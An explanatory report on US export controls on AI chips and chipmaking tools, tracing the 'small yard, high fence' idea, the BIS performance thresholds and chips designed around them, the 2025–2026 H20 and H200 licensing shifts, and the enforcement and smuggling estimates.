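# "Small yard, high fence": the idea behind US export controls on AI chips

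## Where the phrase comes from and what it recommends

"Small yard, high fence" is a rule of thumb that a government should tightly restrict a rival's access to a few technologies that matter a great deal to military strength, and leave most other trade open. The yard is the set of restricted technologies. The fence is the set of measures that keep them from the countries and buyers the government wants to deny, such as licensing rules, inspections, penalties, and agreements with allies. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Advisor from 2021 to January 2025, used the phrase to justify the controls that the Biden administration placed on AI chips and chipmaking tools starting in October 2022.

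### Licences, BIS and AI chips

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item and the destination, as the Hinrich Foundation explains, so the same chip may need one for China but not for Canada. In the United States, the State Department oversees exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department oversees exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the dual-use rules. Other departments also review licence applications. If they disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and can reach the president, though very few cases have.

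BIS can in practice stop most sales of a product without banning it, by requiring a licence and announcing that it will presume against granting one. It can later relax that policy without taking the product off the list, as it did in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip though not the company's best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) treats the change as one sign that the US government has never settled what end state the controls should produce.

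Developers train an AI model by adjusting an enormous number of internal values through repeated arithmetic, which they spread over thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but a developer needs more of them, more electricity and more time. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing gave three reasons for controlling the best chips: leading AI work takes very large numbers of them, China is not good at making them, and they have significant military as well as civilian uses.

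### From "higher walls" to a small yard

The metaphor predates its use by the people who usually get credit for it. In May 1990, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush's administration proposed shortening the list of goods that Western countries withheld from the Soviet bloc. The announcement, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1990), promised "higher fences around fewer goods". Of the 120 categories on the industrial list, the US wanted to drop 30 and narrow another 13. Personal computers were the obvious candidate for release because they were already widely available.

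Robert Gates, Defense Secretary under Barack Obama, made the fullest early argument for the idea twenty years later. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) called for a system with "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". His main reason was that the government was trying to watch too many items. He had become a deputy director at the CIA in 1982, and part of his job was to track illegal transfers of American technology. He found that the list of controlled items was too long for the agency to monitor, and that analysts were tracking things anyone could buy at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. By 2010 the government was reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approving well over 95 percent of them. It could approve the sale of an F-16 fighter and then require separate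 licences for its latches and lug nuts.

Gates thought a small yard made a high fence possible, because officials who spend less time on easy cases have more time for the dangerous ones. He wanted to sort items into tiers, move each item to a lower tier as it became less sensitive, and save the strictest treatment for "crown jewels", especially technologies that no foreign company or government could duplicate.

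The 95 percent figure, though, covers sales to friendly countries. It is good evidence that the US wasted effort on its allies, but it is little help in deciding how long the list should be for a rival. Gates's examples of danger were terrorist groups and rogue states. An industrial competitor the size of China poses a different problem, because it can buy, copy and improve on many things at once.

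In October 2018, Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, then researchers at two American think tanks, applied the idea to that problem in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. The Trump administration was considering ways to separate the two countries' technology sectors, and Laskai and Sacks argued that the sectors were too entangled for that. American chip firms such as Qualcomm and Intel made large profits in China and spent much of the money on research, so ending those sales would also reduce the research. Ideas also flowed both ways. For example, the American chipmaker Xilinx had just bought DeePhi, a Beijing start-up with highly regarded AI technology.

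They still wanted defences, but precise ones. They argued that policymakers should decide which technologies matter most to national security and where China is furthest behind, since that is where it has most reason to steal. They worried about vague categories, and cited the researcher Martin Chorzempa's warning that a new law defined advanced technology so loosely that it could cover Netflix, because Netflix recommends films by algorithm.

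Laskai and Sacks credited the phrase "small yard, high fence" to Gates. His prepared text of April 2010 mentions walls and items but not a yard, so he may have used the phrase on another occasion, or they may have reworded what he said. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), a study of patents, names Sacks as the first to propose the strategy. That is fair only if it means the strategy towards China, since the idea itself is older.

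### Sacks's three tests

To be useful, the slogan needs criteria for choosing which technologies to control. In May 2019, Sacks told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a technology should generally face tighter control if it meets three conditions.

First, the technology must be essential to military technology. Sacks used "essential" strictly, to exclude things the military merely uses or could use, because armed forces now buy so much ordinary commercial equipment. Second, knowledge of the technology must be scarce outside a small group of experts in the US and like-minded countries. Third, the US must have a real lead, and any other countries developing the technology must enforce similar controls. Otherwise, foreign manufacturers have a reason to design their products without American parts, and the US loses sales without keeping the technology from anyone.

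Advanced AI chips do well on the second and third tests, at least while the few countries that can make them and their tools cooperate. The first test is harder to meet because a chip that trains a weapons-targeting model can also train a translation system, and on Sacks's strict reading, being "usable by the military" is not enough. Anyone who wants AI chips inside the yard therefore has to predict that AI itself will become essential to military power.

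Sacks declined to give the committee a list, saying that "we cannot know ahead of time" which technologies will prove crucial. She proposed tests instead, with regular reviews by people from industry as well as the military. This uncertainty is a reason not to restrict whole fields on a hunch, but a government that waits for proof may act after the technology has spread. She also pointed out that once researchers publish AI code openly, nobody can realistically stop it from crossing borders. Chips are a much better candidate for export controls because they are physical objects made by a handful of suppliers.

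### Sullivan's version

Sullivan set out his approach in four speeches. The most consequential, given at a technology conference in September 2022, did not mention a yard. According to the White House text, he said the US had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, but that this was no longer enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (which calculate and store data, respectively), he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

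Sullivan also wanted to use export controls to hold back a rival's capabilities more generally, a broader aim than Gates's, which was to stop dangerous items from reaching dangerous people. He argued that controls could harm adversaries and, over time, weaken their forces. His example was the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he said had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment.

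Sullivan used the yard metaphor on 12 October 2022, days after BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools. According to the White House transcript, he noted that think tanks and universities had cited the concept for years and added, "We are now implementing it." He then gave his own test: "Chokepoints for foundational technologies have to be inside that yard." A chokepoint is a product or tool that a rival needs and that only a few suppliers, in the US or allied countries, can make. The requirement that few suppliers can make it resembles Sacks's second and third tests. But "foundational" is looser than "essential to military technology", and a chokepoint may be several steps removed from any weapon, such as a machine that makes part of a chip.

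In an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Sullivan rejected Beijing's description of the controls as a "technology blockade". According to the White House transcript, he said the measures covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries intent on challenging the US militarily. He wanted "de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling", and he noted that trade between the US and China had set a record the year before. The trade record shows that the administration had not cut off commerce in general, but it doesn't show that the yard was small in the sectors the controls touched, since a country can import record quantities of other goods while losing access to an entire class of computer.

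His fullest defence came at Brookings in October 2024. A return to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals would be a mistake, he said in the White House transcript, but conditions had changed since the 1990s, so "we've got to meet somewhere in the middle". He listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

- Which sensitive technologies are, or will probably become, foundational to national security?
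- Where does the US have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
- Can competitors get substitutes soon, from their own firms or from third countries?
- How broad and deep a coalition could the US build and sustain around the control?

Sacks would have approved of the last two. The first is considerably broader than her military test, because it includes technologies that are not yet foundational but probably will be. Sullivan also hedged his closing assurance. He said that the yard was small and that "we're not looking to expand it needlessly", which leaves room for expansion that officials consider necessary.

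### Whether the largest possible lead fits in a small yard

The two aims are compatible in principle. The size of the yard is the number of technologies the government restricts, and the lead is how far ahead it tries to stay in each. A government could want an enormous lead in two technologies and be indifferent to the rest.

Aiming for a fixed lead and aiming for the largest possible lead produce different restrictions over time. Suppose the best chips on the market belong to generation ten. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead restricts generations nine and ten and allows exports of generation eight. When generation twelve arrives, it restricts eleven and twelve and releases nine and ten, so the yard still covers two generations. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to release nine and ten, so it now restricts four generations, and the oldest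 of them may by then be in ordinary commercial products.

In *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC*, Kilcrease says the small yard originally meant a lead of one or two generations. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.) She says that in his September 2022 speech, Sullivan replaced that goal with an attempt to freeze Chinese competitors in place, and gave up on separating civilian from military buyers in China, which had become very hard to do. She generally supports the policy, but notes that the technologies inside the yard are, by the government's own account, fundamental to future economic growth, "so this yard is not so small after all".

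Paul Triolo, a technology consultant and critic of the controls, makes a related complaint in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. He argues that officials promised a small yard while calling chips, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology all matters of national security, and that they never clearly defined "advanced". The first charge somewhat overstates what Sullivan said in September 2022. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as priorities for American leadership, but called for the largest possible lead in a narrower group of technologies, with chips as his example. The second charge has more force. The October 2022 controls set the threshold for advanced logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre manufacturing generation, when leading producers had already reached 7 and 5 (smaller numbers mean newer processes). Triolo sees this as a failure of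 definition, but it could equally be what the policy intended, since a government that wants the biggest lead it can get would set the threshold well behind the frontier.

Sullivan's best answer rests on the word "possible". If substitutes are available, or allies refuse to join, a further restriction adds nothing to the lead, and his third and fourth questions would rule it out. That is a limit, but it depends on officials judging foreign suppliers and allied patience correctly, year after year. The old rule set a number, and people still slip back towards it. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as an effort to stay "several generations ahead", which is closer to the policy he said he was replacing. In The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS called the strategy's two goals, fundamentally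 shifting the technology contest and not upending the global economy, "inherently in conflict". "Inherently" seems too strong, because the goals conflict only when the lead depends on technologies that the rest of the economy also uses. Chips are about the clearest example.

### The two rivals

Broad decoupling would separate the American and Chinese technology sectors as far as possible. Its nearest precedent is CoCom, the informal committee through which the US and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 until 1994 (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). Supporters of decoupling doubt that anyone can sort harmless technology from harmful, because commercial advances can feed military ones. If they are right, a small yard leaves most of the dangerous technology uncontrolled. But decoupling would carry the cost that Laskai and Sacks described, and allies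 that trade heavily with China are unlikely to follow.

The case for largely open trade is that a country stays secure by staying ahead of its rivals. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies report on Soviet access to American research, preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy. Kilcrease uses "run faster" for the version that guided policy towards China in the 2000s and 2010s. Under this strategy, American firms would sell everywhere and put the revenue into research to stay ahead, and the armed forces would buy the results. Export controls were only a backstop. The strategy works as long as the leader innovates faster than its rivals. Kilcrease dates the loss of confidence in it to the mid-2010s, when Huawei came to dominate global telecommunications networks and China announced plans to lead in strategic industries.

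Versions of both rival positions persist in the debate over AI chips, which is now mostly about computing power and hardly about trade in general. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes one camp, including the AI developer Anthropic, that wants the tightest possible controls because AI may soon build its own successors and give the leader a decisive advantage. The other camp, which includes Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, sees AI that improves AI as another step in normal development. It would rather keep China dependent on American chips than push it to make its own. The title of Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* sums up the disagreement. If AI far beyond human ability is close, even a short delay for China could be worth a lot of lost revenue. If it is decades off, China has time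 to build its own chip industry, and American firms will have given up the market in the meantime.

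## How the rules decide which chips and tools are restricted

To turn a word like "foundational" into a rule exporters can follow, BIS has to define restricted goods by properties listed on a specification sheet. It has changed which properties it uses several times since October 2022, mostly because chipmakers kept producing chips that scored low on the old measures but could still do much of the work of restricted ones.

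### October 2022: two thresholds at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the first test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It gave military reasons, such as nuclear weapons design, missile development and autonomous military systems, and cited China's use of AI for surveillance. A chip bound for China needed a licence if it passed both a computing threshold and an interconnect threshold.

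To check a chip against the computing threshold, which was 4,800, the exporter multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The rule's example is a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones, both of which come to 4,800. The weighting makes sense because AI chips typically do about twice as many operations per second when each one uses half as many bits. The exporter has to use the highest result the chip can achieve, but may ignore the inflated speeds that makers advertise for data consisting largely of zeros.

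The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting data both to and from other chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange partial results, so a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. The threshold also excluded gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale that same month. The 4090 had slightly more computing power than the company's A100 data-centre chip, but no fast link to other cards.

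The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip needed a licence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but a 400-gigabyte link. The A800 needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100.

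*A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence* (December 2023), a paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal. But BIS concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Engineers can partly make up for a link that is a third slower by arranging the calculation so that the chips exchange less data.

### October 2023: total performance and density

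A year later BIS dropped the interconnect threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) renamed the computing measure total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more carefully, after companies complained that there were several ways to do the sum. BIS also added a second measure, performance density:

- **TPP** = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation, using whichever type of operation gives the highest result
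- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic circuits, in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors of modern manufacturing processes, typically 16 nanometres or below, and leaves out separate stacks of memory.

Removing the interconnect threshold was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both have a TPP above 4,800, although Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the density threshold would capture them. The density threshold prevents a different workaround. If a company split the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the old TPP threshold of 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. The density threshold would still cover these chips because each would have the same density as the H100.

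BIS could have stopped this by lowering the TPP line, but that would also have restricted products it didn't care about. CSET thinks officials wanted a line of 1,600 and realised that, by itself, it would cover discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards. For example, Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000, which is above that line, but its density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) is only about 2.5, compared with more than 19 for the H100.

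The other new criterion was whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centres. For chips that meet it, CSET gives these cut-offs:

- **Full licence:** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92.
- **Notification:** TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 with density between 1.6 and 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density between 3.2 and 5.92.
- **No licence under these thresholds:** anything lower.

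These thresholds never require a full licence for other chips, such as gaming cards. Those chips fall into the notification class at a TPP of 4,800 or more and are unrestricted below that. For a sale to China, the seller notifies BIS in advance, and the government has 25 days to object.

The table applies the cut-offs to four Nvidia products, using published specifications for the full-speed versions.

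| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Treatment for China under the October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Full licence |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | Full licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | None needed |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.6 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.68 | Notification |

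The A100 has a density of 6.04, and Rhodium Group's *All In* notes that BIS set the 5.92 threshold slightly below it. In effect, BIS chose this odd-looking figure to cover a chip it had already decided to restrict.

### Chips built to fit the rule

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is also below the relevant cut-off of 3.2. The chip has about the same area as the H100, but much of its circuitry is switched off. This lowers its density as well as its TPP, because the unused silicon still counts as area.

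The A800, which Nvidia sold under the first rule, kept all of the A100's computing power, whereas the H20, designed for the second, has about 15 percent of the H100's. If the aim was to make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models, the second rule worked much better, even though Nvidia again found a chip it could sell.

The rule did not measure memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the standard H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to fetch the model's stored values repeatedly while doing fairly little arithmetic on each. The H20 was therefore rather good for running finished models, though poor for training them.

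Any published threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. The notification class was partly a defence against this, because it created a band of uncertainty below the full-licence threshold. Rhodium Group points out that a company designing a chip for that band had to consider that BIS might move the thresholds after seeing the workarounds. Nvidia instead designed to the band's lower limit.

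A fixed line that once covered only the best data-centre hardware also comes to cover ordinary products as chips improve. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, passed the A100's TPP only two years after the A100 appeared. Its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700. Nvidia responded by selling slightly slower versions of both cards in China, each with a TPP just under 4,800.

BIS anticipated this problem and said it had exempted weaker non-data-centre chips so that the rule would not "increasingly control" them over time. It also asked for suggestions on how to refine the exemption. But the exemption stops at a TPP of 4,800, so BIS would have to raise that limit regularly to keep the same class of product exempt.

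CSET says the 2023 criteria covered "a lot more chips", including some not needed to train the most advanced models. More items required paperwork than were restricted. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the 2022 rules affected tens of millions of parts, software items and other goods, and that someone had to check or mark each one. Another commenter said only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rules. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

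### Controls on chipmaking tools

Restricting finished chips would have little lasting effect if China could make its own, so the October 2022 rule also covered chipmaking equipment. BIS listed particular machines by what they can do, much as it listed chips. It also required a licence for any product subject to US export rules, however ordinary, if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

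The second method needs a definition of "advanced". For logic chips, BIS used the 16/14-nanometre generation that Triolo criticised. For the two main kinds of memory, it chose DRAM (working memory) with features of 18 nanometres or less, and NAND (long-term storage) with at least 128 layers of cells. Even simple equipment for a factory that makes such chips can need a licence, so the rules can cover a pump as well as a machine that prints circuits. This part of the rules fits least well with the idea of a short list of critical items.

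The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that it could not rely on knowing what each chip was for. A factory can make chips for phones and missiles on the same equipment, and BIS wrote that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made restricted uses harder to identify. It therefore restricted the capacity to make advanced chips, whatever their intended use.

In October 2023, a companion rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the tool controls to cover more of the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. BIS considered both the size of the pattern and overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up one layer with another. The overlay threshold included machines accurate to 2.4 nanometres. Overlay matters because a factory without the best lithography machines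 can still make fine features by printing in several passes, but only if the passes line up.

A rule aimed only at the best chipmaking machine would have missed an older one that could do the same job with more steps. BIS had already seen a similar problem with the A800 chip. But the older machines also make many ordinary chips, so restricting them brought more commercial production inside the yard.

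### December 2024: memory, more tools and more companies

On 2 December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. HBM was a chokepoint in Sullivan's sense because even a company with a good processor design needs it to feed data to the processor, and only three firms supplied nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

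The new test was another density measure, the memory's data rate divided by its area. A stack needed a licence if it moved more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, and BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this. The rule therefore restricted HBM as a whole, not just the most advanced kinds, with a limited exception for some slower stacks.

The control applied to HBM sold separately. If a manufacturer had packaged the memory with a processor, BIS judged the finished chip mainly by its processing performance. China could therefore no longer freely buy HBM stacks for its own AI chips, but it could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

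The same package added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software for designing or producing chips. BIS also put 140 more organisations, including Chinese toolmakers and chip factories, on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that need a licence. It included the toolmakers because China could otherwise use their machines to replace the foreign ones it had lost. Each addition follows from the one before, and the reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

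### The H20 is stopped, then readmitted

The second Trump administration first tightened the rules for the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory speed, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two. BIS imposed this requirement by notifying the company directly. It did not change the published TPP and density thresholds, and the H20 was still below all of them.

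Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* dates the reversal to three months later, when officials assured Nvidia it could resume sales. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold in China under the new licences.

Between April and August, the government changed its view of what the H20 sale was worth and required a payment for it, though the chip's specifications stayed the same. Payment is not a criterion in any of the tests described so far, from Sacks's three conditions to Sullivan's four questions, and it does not make a chip less useful to an army.

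### The 2026 policy for the H200

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, announcing that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the full-licence threshold and nearly seven times the H20's.

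The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider each licence application for qualifying chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory data rate below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, narrowly qualifies, so BIS again seems to have set the limits around known products. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are far above the TPP limit.

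This time BIS also made it harder to design a chip for the gap. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't build a new product for China with a TPP of 20,999. The seller must also meet several other conditions:

- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number of the same chip shipped to customers for use in the United States.
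- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
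- The sale must comply with the existing bans on military uses and users.

Most of these conditions concern quantity, supply and use. Earlier rules restricted chips by how powerful they were, and a buyer could have any number of chips below the threshold. The volume cap limits total computing power, which makes sense when a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more. But it ties China's allowance to American purchases of the same chip, so the cap rises with American demand regardless of the military risk.

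Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that chips sent to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so the chips have to enter the United States before going on to China. The government can then have them tested, and it collects its 25 percent as an import tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in an agency press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that he also pressed his staff to approve applications faster. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong,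 according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it set up its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. US licences reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

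On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission.

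Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of these chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That seems too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it comes to only $4,000 each, and an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the chips as sales in that quarter, or the reported number of chips is too high.

The halt came a day after the US issued new rules on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The halt was Nvidia's decision and did not change the January licensing policy. At the start of December 2026, the H200 was still restricted but Washington was willing to license it. However, Beijing was blocking most imports, and Nvidia had no plans to ship more.

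## How the restrictions are upheld, and where they leak

Most of the companies that could supply China with restricted chips or tools operate outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and Dutch and Japanese firms make many of the machines chip factories depend on. The US government applies its controls to these companies through the foreign direct product rule for goods, the Entity List for named buyers, and agreements with allied governments.

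### A chip made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip and a customer wants it sent straight to Shanghai. The chip never enters the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not apply. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, and it works in three steps:

1. The exporter checks how the factory made the chip. The chip falls under the rule if it is the direct product of certain US software or know-how, or of a plant whose main equipment is. Chip designers use American design software and TSMC's factories contain American machines, so practically every leading AI chip qualifies.
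2. The exporter compares the chip with the performance thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800.
3. If the chip meets both conditions, US law treats it like one made in the United States, and sending it to China takes a BIS licence.

Without this rule, China could buy advanced chips directly from factories in Taiwan or South Korea. Even with it, a factory may not know who its customer really is. In 2024, a chip made by TSMC was found in an AI processor from Huawei, a company on the Entity List, apparently after another Chinese firm had ordered it.

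BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers contract chipmakers and the firms that package chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer has approved status or there is specific evidence to the contrary. A November 2026 rule removed some ways of overcoming this presumption for certain designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

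### A named company

The Entity List lets BIS restrict sales to specific buyers, even when the product is ordinary. Under a 2018 law, BIS can list foreign organisations it considers a threat and require a licence for any controlled item going to them. Without the list, a Chinese toolmaker could order American valves or software that no performance threshold covers.

The list is weaker if it applies only to goods from the United States, because a listed company can buy the same thing elsewhere. In December 2024, BIS therefore gave some listed companies a "Footnote 5" designation, backed by a new foreign direct product rule (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). Certain chipmaking equipment bound for those companies now needs a US licence even if a foreign firm built it abroad.

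### A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker

That rule could in principle cover almost any modern chipmaking machine. According to the law firm Blank Rome (2024), it applies to items containing any integrated circuit, wherever the circuit was made, because US technology is common in chip production. But BIS excluded exports from certain countries, and from countries with equivalent controls. The Netherlands and Japan are exempt, so their governments decide what their toolmakers may sell.

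In early 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the US controls. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so in September for some lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Until then, American toolmakers lost Chinese sales that their foreign competitors could still make, a failure Sacks's third test was meant to prevent.

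The US could withdraw the exemptions and try to impose its own rules. This would give foreign toolmakers a strong reason to redesign their machines without American parts, and would do little to stop Dutch engineers from servicing machines already in China. Threatening to do this is probably most useful for getting an agreement.

### Smuggling through third countries

Diversion means delivering controlled goods to a forbidden user through a third party or country. In a typical case, a little-known company in Southeast Asia orders servers for its own data centre, and a broker then sends them to China.

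*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best public estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. For the supply method, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the dealer method, it multiplied the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold per year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The supply method gave a median of about 530,000 and the dealer method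 about 700,000.

The results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the chips in the supply count. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of diverted chips, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its dealer model also draws on an earlier estimate by CNAS researchers of 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk based its figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 on that estimate too, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

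Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than the roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents that China legally imported as H20s before the April 2025 restriction. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

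Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They say more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Some of their evidence comes from customs data, which group AI servers with ordinary ones. Average values of $350,000 to $450,000 per server suggest that many contain AI chips.

Even in a well-known case like Megaspeed's, it is hard to establish what happened. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch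 AI lists Megaspeed as a diversion case, though its model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

The amount of smuggling probably also depends on what China can buy legally, because smuggling becomes more profitable each time BIS removes a legal substitute. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, when BIS restricted the A800 and H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled in about three months after BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025. Demand for AI chips was rising anyway, so the controls may not explain all of the increase.

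### From worldwide tiers to five countries

The Biden administration issued its broadest response to diversion days before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries were each limited to about 790 million TPP through 2027, or some 50,000 H100s, though approved companies had separate routes. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, remained largely shut out. The rule also restricted the export of the trained values, or weights, of some advanced AI models.

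A worldwide system makes it harder for smugglers to evade controls by moving their orders to an unregulated country. But the rule also made ordinary sales to friendly countries depend on American permission, which Gates had complained about in 2010. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

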